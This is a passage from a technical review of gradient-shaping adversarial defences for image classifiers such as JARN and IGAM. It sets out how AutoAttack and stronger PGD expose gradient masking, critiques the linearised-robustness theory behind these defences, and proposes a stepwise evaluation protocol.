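Finally, many images can end up with nearly the same adapted gradient. According to *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026), generators can collapse in this way even when training is stable, because most stabilising methods do not constrain how inputs map to outputs. A high average cosine similarity between the adapted gradients of unrelated images indicates this collapse. IGAM's squared difference works against it by giving every image its own target, but JARN has no equivalent term.

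### JARN's claim of stability

Chan and colleagues varied the weight of JARN's discriminator term, the batch size and the discriminator's update interval on CIFAR-10, and concluded that performance was relatively stable. However, the strongest attack they used on CIFAR-10 was PGD20, and JARN's accuracy fell from 27.6% to 15.5% when the number of PGD steps rose from 10 to 20. Settings with similar accuracy at 20 steps could therefore differ at 100, or all be close to zero. FGSM accuracy is even less informative, because training with noise alone gave 67.4% and JARN gave 67.2%. JARN's FGSM accuracy could therefore remain steady across settings even if the discriminator contributed nothing.

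In IGAM's ablation, raising the discriminator weight from 0.5 to 2 increased accuracy under PGD20 fivefold. IGAM is a different method with no adaptor, so this does not contradict the claim about JARN, but it is another reason to doubt it and makes a search over weights important.

Huang and colleagues found a benefit from pairing real and generated images in the loss itself, which uses the difference between their two scores. With both penalties in place, this loss produced all 1,000 kinds of stacked-digit image, compared with 693 for the usual GAN loss. JARN's pairs only share a training step, so this result doesn't show that pairing makes JARN stable, but it is a reason to try a paired loss on gradients.

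### Choosing settings under a weak attack

A setting can improve accuracy under a weak attack by making the classifier robust or by making the attack fail. Choosing the setting with the highest score doesn't distinguish between the two, and trying more settings raises the chance of finding one that masks gradients. A severe example is the four CIFAR-10 students that Chan and colleagues trained with a Tiny-ImageNet teacher, which differ in their weights and in how the teacher's input was enlarged.

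| Enlargement | FGSM | PGD5 | PGD20 | PGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 65.0% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Resizing | 54.0% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Centre padding | 51.6% | 52.2% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| Random padding | 35.8% | 43.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |

Anyone selecting by FGSM or PGD5 would choose the learned enlargement, which is the worst of the four by 19 points under PGD100. Even 100 steps are not always enough. The student with random padding does better under PGD100 than under a single FGSM step, so PGD100 must have missed adversarial examples that FGSM found. Chan and colleagues tested their Tiny-ImageNet students only with PGD5, so the settings for that dataset have the weakest support in the table of published settings.

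Adversarial training has the same problem when it uses a weak attack. A network that Chan and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had 94.5% accuracy under FGSM, higher than its 91.7% clean accuracy, but only 0.01% under PGD20. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* attributes such collapses, known as catastrophic overfitting, to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that the network learns instead of real robustness. Searching over settings can also lead to such shortcuts, even when training uses no attack.

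The search therefore needs a stronger attack than the one used for routine training logs, ideally one that works on the gap between class scores and so does not depend on the loss gradient. To limit compute, it can run on 1,000 images held out from the training set. At 20% robust accuracy, the standard error is then about 1.3 points, so a lead of one or two points is not enough to prefer a setting. When settings are that close, the safer choice is the one whose accuracy falls least as the number of attack steps grows.

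## Testing the robustness claims

Chan and colleagues tested JARN on colour images with FGSM and with PGD of up to 20 steps. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at an epsilon of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD5 | PGD10 | PGD20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise only | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
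| Seven-step adversarial training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

JARN is 11 points ahead of adversarial training under FGSM but 30 points behind it after 20 PGD steps. It is also ahead on clean data, so a comparison limited to clean and FGSM accuracy would favor it. Compared with noise alone, the discriminator adds nothing under FGSM, about 5 points at 5 PGD steps, and 8 points at 10 and 20 steps.

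The SVHN results at the same epsilon follow a similar pattern. JARN's accuracy was 57.5% after 5 steps, 37.7% after 10 and 26.8% after 20, compared with 9.2% for noise alone after 20. The discriminator contributed more here, but accuracy was again falling when the test stopped. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.3, JARN kept 98.1% accuracy under both 5 and 40 steps, 0.7 points below its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero.

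### AutoAttack's result for JARN

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on 49 networks from published defences. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and more than 10 points lower for 13. AutoAttack reduced JARN's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0.26%, compared with the reported 15.5%. RobustBench lists the same 0.26%, with a clean accuracy of 93.79%. It lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network and 0.0% for an ordinary network.

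The network that failed was trained with JARN alone, without the single-step adversarial training added in the variant JARN-AT1. Its clean accuracy is close to the 93.9% that Chan and colleagues reported for JARN and far from the 84.8% they reported for JARN-AT1. Croce and Hein also compare their result with 15.5%, which is JARN's accuracy under PGD20, while JARN-AT1 had 46.7%. They retrained the network from Chan and colleagues' code, so it may differ somewhat from the original. The similar clean accuracy makes a large difference unlikely, but Croce and Hein did not publish a 20-step PGD result to check this directly.

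AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD takes 100 steps. The initial step size is $2\epsilon$, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. APGD checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22 steps. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

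The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, which fails when a classifier is extremely confident. Suppose the true class has a score of 10 and the next three classes have 4, 2 and 0. The true class then has a probability of 0.997. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change any prediction, but the other probabilities, and with them the input gradient, then round to zero. The second version avoids this by using a ratio of score differences:

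$$-\frac{f_y - f_t}{f_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_{(3)} + f_{(4)}\big)}$$

$f_y$ is the true class's score, $f_t$ is the score of a chosen wrong class, and $f_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score. If the wrong class is the one with a score of 4, the ratio is $-6/9$, or $-0.67$, and multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change it. AutoAttack runs this version once for each of nine wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

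The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, using a linear approximation of the boundary between classes. The fourth, Square, changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack.

| Attack | JARN | Mądry and colleagues' network |
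|---|---|---|
| None | 93.79% | 87.14% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 2.06% | 44.75% |
| APGD, score ratio | 0.53% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 58.13% | 44.75% |
| Square | 71.43% | 53.10% |
| All four | 0.26% | 44.04% |

JARN would have ranked well above the PGD-trained network if tested with only FAB or only Square. It therefore seems to make adversarial examples harder for some attacks to find, but not to remove them. That is little protection, because an attacker needs only one attack that works, and it need not be new. Plain PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and five random starts, reduced JARN's accuracy to 1.89%.

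Croce and Hein did not test JARN's MNIST network, but their other results cast doubt on its 98.1% accuracy. The best of the nine MNIST networks they tested kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the one from Mądry and colleagues kept 88.50%. Square found more adversarial examples than any of the gradient-based attacks for eight of the nine networks. PGD is therefore a weak test on this dataset, even with 40 steps.

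### Accuracy that is still falling

JARN's original CIFAR-10 results already gave reason to doubt its robustness. Doubling the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20 removed 44% of JARN's remaining accuracy, compared with 3% for the adversarially trained network. JARN's accuracy was still falling steeply at 20 steps, the last point reported, so the results can't be used to estimate where it would level off. The same calculation can be done for the CIFAR-10 students that Chan and colleagues trained with IGAM.

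| Network | PGD10 | PGD20 | Share lost from 10 to 20 steps | PGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARN | 27.6% | 15.5% | 44% | 1.89% (retrained, five starts) |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, learned enlargement | 44.5% | 32.4% | 27% | 18.7% |
| IGAM, MNIST teacher | 56.9% | 43.5% | 24% | not reported |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, resizing | 47.6% | 45.1% | 5% | 43.0% |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 47.3% | 45.9% | 3% | 45.3% |

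The student with the learned enlargement fell from 58.8% at 5 steps to 18.7% at 100, while the one with plain resizing levelled off near 43%. The resizing student's curve closely follows that of adversarial training, which makes its result the most credible of the IGAM results.

The student of the MNIST teacher looks more like the one that collapsed. Its accuracy fell by 7 points between 5 and 10 attack steps and by 13 points between 10 and 20, so it was still falling when the test ended. If it then lost the same share of its accuracy as the student with the learned enlargement, it would have about 25% accuracy left at 100 steps. The CIFAR-100 student of the MNIST teacher also lost 24% of its accuracy between 10 and 20 steps, while the student of a CIFAR-10 teacher lost 10%. The surprising finding that a digit classifier can teach robustness on photographs therefore rests on attacks that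 stopped while accuracy was still falling.

A flat curve means that this attack has stopped finding adversarial examples, possibly because its gradients have become useless, so it doesn't prove robustness either. When Croce and Hein ran plain PGD with 100 steps on another CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 78.94% at all three step sizes they tried, but AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Nearly every entry of that network's input gradient was zero, for the same reason as in the example with the scores multiplied by 100.

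IGAM's students therefore need to be tested with AutoAttack too, including the one that levelled off. Neither RobustBench nor Croce and Hein's paper has a result for IGAM or JARN-AT1. Chan and colleagues released IGAM's code and models, so readers can check the 43% figure before relying on it.

### JARN's evidence against gradient masking

Chan and colleagues tested JARN in two ways for gradient masking, which can make a defence appear to work when it doesn't. The first was a transfer attack, which creates adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another. If PGD fails because a network's own gradients are misleading, examples made on another network may still succeed, so lower accuracy under transfer than under direct attack is a sign of masking.

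JARN had the opposite pattern. Attacking it directly with PGD20 lowered its accuracy the most, to 15.5%. Its accuracy was 17.4% on examples made on a second JARN network and 76.7% on examples made on an adversarially trained network. Chan and colleagues concluded that JARN's robustness does not rely on gradient masking.

The test was weak because the only source of adversarial examples other than JARN itself was an adversarially trained network. JARN-AT1 had 63.0% accuracy on that network's examples, 14 points less than JARN, although it was 31 points better than JARN under direct attack. Chan and colleagues attribute JARN's lead on these examples to its higher clean accuracy. If they are right, the examples barely worked as attacks, and the test measured little more than ordinary accuracy. Testing an ordinary network on the same examples could have shown this. If it also scored about 76%,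 JARN's score would not be evidence of robustness. It would also have been useful to test JARN on examples made from an ordinary network.

The examples from the second JARN network were almost as effective as the direct attack, with a gap of only 2 points. For JARN-AT1 the gap was much wider, with 59.3% accuracy under transfer from another JARN-AT1 network and 46.7% under direct attack. A direct attack uses the network's exact weights, so it should be clearly stronger than a transfer attack. The small gap on JARN suggests that 20 steps had not yet exploited the network's particular weaknesses.

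As a second piece of evidence, they plotted the classification loss around an image along the adversarial perturbation and one random direction. JARN's loss was about ten times lower than the ordinary network's, and its surface was less steep. But an image has 3,072 dimensions, so a plot of two omits nearly all the directions an attacker could take. The adversarial direction also comes from the attack whose strength is in doubt. If that attack stopped before finding the strongest perturbation, the plot may miss the steepest direction.

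A lower loss can also reflect lower confidence. Suppose that in a two-class problem the wrong class leads by 20 points after an attack, so the loss is about 20. Dividing all scores by 10 reduces the loss to about 2.1 without changing the incorrect prediction.

Even a conclusive test for masking would not have shown that JARN was robust. PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples once it had enough steps, so JARN's gradients do lead attacks to them, but slowly. Chan and colleagues may have been largely right that JARN does not depend on masking, but they ran their attack for too few steps.

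### Uninformative gradients in a 2026 defence

More attack steps do not always help. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. For each training image, the network picks a class, half the time by sampling from its own predicted probabilities and otherwise uniformly at random, and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. Training uses no adversarial examples and does not target the input gradient.

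On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was only 2 points lower. But its accuracy fell to 8.29% on adversarial examples that PGD had generated using the ordinary network. The network was therefore still vulnerable to adversarial examples, but PGD missed many of them when it used the network's own gradients.

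Zou and colleagues traced this to the gradients along the attack's path. In the ordinary network, the cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive steps was about 0.8, so the steps added up. In the reward-trained network it was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the last, and the gradients were only about a sixth as long.

A separate experiment with AutoAttack also exposed the problem. After the cross-entropy version of APGD, accuracy was 16.71% for the reward-trained network and 15.42% for the ordinary one. After Square, the last of the four attacks, the figures were 11.96% and 11.6%. Zou and colleagues rightly conclude that their training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

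The size of the perturbations could also have raised suspicion. PGD had an l2 limit of 7.0, four times the l2 length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255. The highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under l2 attack in Croce and Hein's tests was 72.91%, at a limit of 0.5. A network trained without adversarial examples is very unlikely to keep 56% accuracy at a limit fourteen times as large.

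Zou and colleagues recommend combining reward training with adversarial training. The combined network had 36.27% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of APGD, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. This gain may be real, but the combined network still masks its gradients. Its accuracy was 46.91% on PGD examples made on the network itself, but 22.56% on those made on the network trained with adversarial training alone.

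### A test protocol

The tests below are ordered from least to most compute, since a defence that fails one does not need the rest. Every test should also include the same architecture with ordinary, noise-only and adversarial training, at the same norm and epsilon.

1. **Run PGD until more steps make no difference.** Start with 20 steps and keep doubling the number until accuracy falls by less than half a point. Repeat this with several step sizes, because no single one suits every network. With 100 steps and five starts, PGD left JARN with 1.89% at a step size of $\epsilon/10$ and 9.67% at $2\epsilon$. For another defence in Croce and Hein's tests, the small step left 17.04% and the large one 4.39%.

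2. **Restart from different random points.** Use at least five starts, and count an image as correct only if every run fails on it. Two runs may each leave 50 of 100 images correct, but if only 30 images survive both, robust accuracy is at most 30%. Averaging the runs would hide this.

3. **Change the loss.** Run the same attack on the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score, and on the score ratio that AutoAttack uses. One network in Croce and Hein's tests kept more than 85% under PGD with cross-entropy and less than 2% with the score gap.

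4. **Attack without the network's gradients.** Run Square, and also transfer examples from an ordinary network and from an adversarially trained one. If any of these leaves lower accuracy than the direct attack, the gradients are misleading. The reverse result proves little, since JARN kept 71.43% under Square.

5. **Increase epsilon until accuracy reaches zero.** With a large enough perturbation, an attacker can turn any image into plain grey, so accuracy that stays high means that the attack is failing.

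6. **Run AutoAttack on the whole test set.** An image that survives every attack needs about 1,000 forward and backward passes for the two versions of APGD alone, and another 5,000 forward passes for Square. A weak network takes much less time if each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones.

JARN and IGAM add no noise when they classify test images, so the standard version of AutoAttack applies. Classifiers that add noise at test time need a different version, because a single noisy gradient is unreliable. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step.

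### Attacks fitted to the defence

The last test has to be adapted to how the defence works. AutoAttack runs the same way on every network, and Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimum test. RobustBench therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy under any known attack, which for several defences is well below the AutoAttack figure.

One of these defences replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. The network's output then changes abruptly as the image changes, which makes gradients unreliable for attacks. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, mostly because of Square. Running Square with thirty restarts and APGD with one lowered this to 7.40%. Another defence adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adding examples that APGD had made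 on the original network reduced this to 64.20%. A third inserts an operation that removes small variations in a network's features. APGD lowered its accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10% by using an approximate derivative for that operation in the backward pass.

Attacks on JARN and IGAM need to work around the input gradients that the discriminator has shaped. One way is to copy the finished classifier and train the copy for a few epochs on the classification loss alone. The copy should still make much the same predictions, but the discriminator's influence on its gradients should fade. APGD can then attack the copy, and the resulting images can be starting points for an attack on the original. Attacking an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture gives a second set of starting points. If successive gradients point in opposite directions, as in Zou and colleagues' network, averaging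 each gradient over several slightly noisy versions of the image may stabilize the attack.

An adversarial example counts only if it fools the original classifier with a perturbation no larger than epsilon. If these attacks succeed on images that survived AutoAttack, the robust accuracy to report is the share of images that survive AutoAttack and all of these attacks.

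## Why image-like gradients need not protect a classifier

AutoAttack left JARN with 0.26% accuracy, although Chan and colleagues had given a theoretical argument for its robustness. The argument leads from the discriminator's loss to the distance between an image and the nearest point where the prediction changes:

1. The adversarial loss is lowest when every adapted gradient equals its own image.
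2. If the adaptor is left out, the input gradient itself then equals the image.
3. The input gradient is close to the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores.
4. That gradient therefore points along the image, which is the highest possible gradient alignment.
5. Alignment sets an upper bound on linearised robustness, an estimate of the distance to the nearest change of prediction.

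Each step of the argument holds only under conditions that JARN does not meet. Chan and colleagues concede that the bound is not strict and that the adaptor departs from the argument, and they rely on their experiments to support what the argument does not establish.

### Linearised robustness and its bound

The bound comes from *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Let $i$ be the predicted class and $h_j = f_i - f_j$ its lead over class $j$. The lead shrinks fastest when the image moves against $\nabla h_j$. If the slope stayed constant, the lead would reach zero after a distance of $h_j/\|\nabla h_j\|$. Linearised robustness is the smallest of these distances:

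$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{h_j(x)}{\|\nabla h_j(x)\|_2}$$

The closest class by this measure isn't always the one with the second-highest score. If the predicted class leads one class by 2 with a slope of 1, the distance is 2, but if it leads another by 3 with a slope of 6, the distance is only 0.5. Chan and colleagues' version uses the two highest scores, so it can miss the closer class. The formula doesn't include the true label, so a wrong prediction can also have high linearised robustness.

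Write $h$ for the lead that gives the smallest distance. Gradient alignment is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla h(x)|}{\|\nabla h(x)\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Its maximum is $\|x\|$, when the two are parallel.

For a linear classifier without a bias, $h(x) = w \cdot x$, alignment is exactly the distance to the boundary. A perturbation $\delta$ reaches the boundary when $w \cdot \delta = -w \cdot x$. Since $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, the shortest such $\delta$ has length

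$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla h(x)|}{\|\nabla h(x)\|} = \alpha(x)$$

A ReLU network has a similar formula at each image, $h(x) = x \cdot \nabla h(x) + \beta(x)$, where $\beta$ collects the contributions of the biases, including the stored means of batch normalisation. Dividing by $\|\nabla h\|$ gives the bound:

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \frac{|\beta(x)|}{\|\nabla h(x)\|}$$

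Chan and colleagues replace $|\beta(x)|$ with a positive constant, but $|\beta(x)|$ differs between images and changes during training. It is always zero only in a ReLU network without biases, where linearised robustness equals alignment.

### A high upper bound with a nearby boundary

Even a linear classifier can have high alignment and a very close boundary if it has a bias. For example, with $w = (3, 4)$, a bias of −9 and the image $x = (2, 1)$, the score difference is $10 - 9 = 1$, so the boundary is $1/5 = 0.2$ away. The alignment is $10/5 = 2$, and the upper bound on the distance is $2 + 9/5 = 3.8$. Training that raises this bound may leave the distance at 0.2.

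Alignment also depends on how the pixel values are encoded. Subtracting 1 from both values turns the image into $(1, 0)$, and changing the bias to −2 keeps every prediction the same. The boundary is still 0.2 away, but the alignment drops from 2 to 0.6.

The norms are also mismatched, because linearised robustness measures l2 distance, while Chan and colleagues tested JARN against l-infinity attacks. The estimate for l-infinity attacks divides the lead by the gradient's l1 norm, which is the sum of its absolute values. A gradient with an l2 length of 1 has an l1 norm of 55.4 if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 5.5 if it is spread evenly over 30 values. With the same lead, the estimated l-infinity distance to the boundary is about ten times smaller for the first gradient. A full photograph is therefore a poor model for a gradient under an l-infinity limit,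 because almost all its values are non-zero.

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* compared alignment with robustness in MNIST and ImageNet classifiers trained with different strengths of penalty on gradient size, using 1,000 validation images for each. Median alignment rose with median robustness across the ImageNet classifiers. It also rose across the MNIST classifiers, but eventually levelled off. Within any one ImageNet classifier, however, images with better-aligned gradients were not visibly further from the decision boundary, so an image's alignment did not indicate how robustly it was classified.

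The same paper suggests a penalty that would reward alignment directly:

$$\|x\|^2\,\|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2 - \big(x \cdot \nabla f_i(x)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the gradient of the class score is parallel to the image. But halving the gradient also cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the gradient's direction. Any robustness gained might therefore come from smaller gradients rather than better alignment with the image, and the paper warns that experiments would have to separate the two effects.

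### Passing the discriminator without alignment

The first step of the argument is Chan and colleagues' Theorem 3.1, which assumes networks of unlimited capacity. With the best possible discriminator, the adversarial loss becomes

$$L_{\text{adv}} = 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}}, p_u) - \log 4$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_u$ are the densities of the images and the adapted gradients. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so the loss takes its lowest value, $-\log 4$, if every adapted gradient equals its own image.

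Shuffling the gradients among the images does equally well and can destroy alignment. Suppose a dataset contains only the two-pixel images $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, in equal numbers. If each image's gradient equals the other image, the loss is still $-\log 4$, but the alignment is zero for both. Photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1 would keep fairly high alignment after such a shuffle, but only because all their values are positive. For example, two unrelated photographs whose values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Centring the values on zero would reduce it to about zero.

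The theorem also leaves out the classification loss. As that loss approaches zero on an image, so does the input gradient, and the adaptor then produces a uniform colour. Training therefore cannot minimise both the classification loss and the discriminator-based loss at once.

IGAM has a matching result (Theorem 6.1) that its adversarial loss is lowest when the student's gradients equal the teacher's. The proof is the same and allows the same shuffle, but IGAM's squared-difference term rules the shuffle out. Equal gradients still don't guarantee the student the teacher's upper bound, contrary to what Chan and colleagues infer, because the bound also contains $\beta$, which depends on the student's own biases. They acknowledge that the bound is not tight and that the input gradient only approximates the gradient it requires.

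JARN's adaptor can make a gradient look like the image even when the raw gradient points in a very different direction. For example, with the two-pixel image $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the adaptor $\tanh(100g + 0.9)$, the raw gradient $g = (0.00199, -0.00207)$ becomes $(0.8, 0.6)$, which the discriminator cannot distinguish from the image. The cosine similarity between the raw gradient and the image is only 0.12. The adaptor's bias supplies most of the brightness that the adapted gradient shares with the image.

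Replacing the gradient of a score difference with the loss gradient loses information as well. Rearranging the formula for the input gradient, with $y$ as the true class, gives

$$g = -\sum_{c \ne y} p_c\,\nabla(f_y - f_c)$$

so the input gradient averages over all the wrong classes. With two classes, it is parallel to the gradient of the only score difference there is. With three, it can be aligned with the image while none of the score differences is. Suppose both wrong classes have a probability of 0.2 and the gradients of the true class's lead over them are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The input gradient is then $(-0.4, 0)$, which is parallel to the image $(1, 0)$, but each of the two gradients that matter for the boundary is 45 degrees away from it.

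### What one gradient leaves out

Linearised robustness uses the score and slope at a single point. For a classifier with one input, let

$$h(x) = x - 1.5\big(1 - \cos(20(x-1))\big)$$

and let the image be $x = 1$. The cosine term is zero there, so $h(1) = 1$. The slope is $h'(x) = 1 - 30\sin(20(x-1))$, which is also 1. The linearised distance is therefore 1. The alignment is 1 as well, the maximum for this image, and no bias term is needed to make up the difference.

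But the prediction changes much closer than that. At $x = 0.94$ the cosine term has grown to 0.956, which makes $h$ about −0.02. The sign of $h$ changes at about 0.941 on one side and 1.064 on the other, so the true distance is about 0.06, one-seventeenth of the estimate. A ReLU network can approximate this curve arbitrarily closely, so the example is not limited to smooth functions.

Perfect alignment can even imply a distance to the decision boundary that no accurate classifier could have. In a ReLU network without biases, perfect alignment makes the linearised distance equal to the length of the image, which is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image with values around 0.5. Suppose an image from a different class differs from it by 0.2 at every pixel value. The two images are then about 11 apart. If the classifier labels both correctly, a boundary crosses the line between them, so at least one of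 them is within about 5.5 of that boundary.

Curvature does not always make the estimate this inaccurate. In the experiments that penalised gradient size, linearised robustness correlated strongly with the distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded, on both MNIST and ImageNet. But those classifiers were not trained to have image-like gradients. JARN rewards such gradients at the points it samples during training, and a classifier may have them there without changing much between those points.

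JARN's input noise partly solves this by moving the points around. In the one-input example, noise drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 would put about 38% of the noisy copies beyond the sign change. The classification loss would be high on these copies, and training would flatten the ripple.

Noise works far less well with 3,072 inputs. An attack that changes every value by $\epsilon$ moves the image a distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$ in one direction. Independent noise drawn uniformly from $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$ has a standard deviation of only $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$ along that direction, so the attack moves the image $\sqrt{3 \times 3072} = 96$ standard deviations. If the prediction changes a third of the way along, a noisy copy would have to land 32 standard deviations out in that direction to reveal the change, which in practice never happens. PGD searches for such points, and adversarial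 training can then correct the classifier's predictions on them.

Chan and colleagues also suggest informally that JARN is robust because requiring gradients to look like images without noise limits the kinds of gradient possible, which leaves an attack fewer paths to a high loss. This may slow an attack down, but an attacker needs only one path, and an image-like direction could provide it.

### Adding the same function to every class score

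Image-like gradients may also be unrelated to how a classifier decides. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observed that adding the same function $q(x)$ to all class scores changes each score's gradient by $\nabla q$ but leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

This makes it easy to give any classifier class-score gradients that look like the image. Let $q(x) = 5\|x\|^2$, whose gradient is $10x$. Suppose that at an image of length 28, a class-score gradient has length 10 and is at right angles to the image. Adding $q$ to every class score gives this gradient a component of 280 along the image and leaves 10 at right angles to it, so its cosine similarity with the image becomes 0.999. The classifier still makes the same predictions and is exactly as vulnerable as before.

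*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a similar change on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. In the altered network, heatmaps computed from the class scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever the class. Heatmaps computed after the softmax stayed the same.

The loss gradient is immune to this change. Write $J_c$ for the gradient of class $c$'s score, as before. With $q$ added, the input gradient becomes

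$$\sum_c (p_c - y_c)(J_c + \nabla q) = g + \nabla q \sum_c (p_c - y_c) = g$$

because the predicted probabilities and the label both add up to 1. A regulariser on the loss gradient, as in JARN, IGAM and KDIGA, therefore cannot be satisfied by adding a common function. The same goes for a regulariser on the gradient of a score difference. A regulariser on the gradient of a single class score can be, and so can GREAT's defence, because the gradient its auxiliary network receives, $(p_y - 1)J_y$, changes with $q$.

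Training the loss gradient removes this loophole, but Srinivas and Fleuret point out that loss gradients can also differ widely while the losses hardly differ. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to a loss changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. JARN's noise does help here. The slope of such a short ripple varies from one noisy copy to the next, so the classifier can't use it to produce a steady image-like gradient.

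### Robustness off the data manifold

Kaur and colleagues left open why robust classifiers have image-like gradients if those gradients don't produce robustness. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* proposes that the cause lies in the directions in which a classifier is robust. Natural images fill only a small part of pixel space. This part can be pictured as a curved surface, called the data manifold. Moving along the surface turns one natural image into another, for example by rotating a car slightly, while moving off it produces an unnatural image, such as a car covered in faint noise.

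At any image, the gradient of a classifier's output $f$ splits into a part along the surface, $\nabla f_{\text{on}}$, and a part at right angles to it, $\nabla f_{\text{off}}$. Small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the output by an average squared amount of about $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. If the noise is restricted to directions off the surface, the amount is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2$. The ratio

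$$\frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

therefore measures two things at once: how much of the classifier's sensitivity is to unnatural changes, and how far its gradient departs from the surface. Being relatively robust off the manifold and having gradients that lie along it are the same property, at least for very small noise.

Robust training tends to lower this ratio because the classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell the classes apart, but none off it, so a penalty on sensitivity reduces it more easily off the surface. In experiments with ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, which used an autoencoder to estimate the surface, increasing the penalty first reduced sensitivity off the surface, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. Under a very strong penalty, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. This would explain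 why gradients look most natural at an intermediate level of robustness. The explanation rests mainly on these experiments, since there is no proof that robust training must behave this way.

Even if JARN pushes gradients onto the surface, the equivalence implies only that the classifier is relatively robust off it, because the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. If the part along the surface has length 3 and the part off it has length 1, the ratio is 0.1. Multiplying both by 100 leaves the ratio at 0.1 but makes the classifier a hundred times as sensitive to noise in every direction. The equivalence also holds only for very small noise, so it is no better a guide than linearised robustness to what happens at 8/255.

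By this account, JARN also compares gradients with the wrong reference. The paper separates the signal, meaning the parts of an image that carry information about the class, from the rest, such as a background unrelated to the label. It proves that the gradients of an ideal classifier are zero outside the signal. JARN's discriminator compares gradients with whole photographs, so it could easily reject a gradient that was blank over the background. A gradient exactly parallel to the photograph would be even stranger, because fading the whole picture would then be the quickest way to reduce the classifier's lead.

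Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, found that a classifier can have recognisable gradients without being robust, or be robust without having them. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 in several ways, then followed each classifier's gradients for 2,048 steps from random noise towards a chosen class. They argue that this produces recognisable pictures only if the classifier is smooth and its boundaries separate the classes well.

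In Helland and VanHoudnos's comparison, the most robust useful classifier came from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images. Its pictures were less recognisable than those of classifiers trained on FGSM or PGD examples. When they raised the TRADES penalty to an extreme, the classifier labelled every image a ship, so no perturbation could change its prediction, and its pictures showed nothing recognisable. A classifier trained by defensive distillation, which smooths the predicted probabilities, produced more recognisable pictures than an ordinary one, but small perturbations still reduced its accuracy to zero. They judged the pictures by eye, so the finer differences between them are less certain than the two extreme cases.

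## Shaping input gradients without a discriminator

JARN needs a discriminator because there is no known formula for how natural a gradient looks. Other methods also aim for robustness by shaping the gradient, but they use targets that can be written as formulas. Some penalise the gradient's size, and others compare its direction with a chosen image. None of them has to balance a second network against the classifier during training, and several keep substantial accuracy under AutoAttack.

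### Why a small gradient limits the loss

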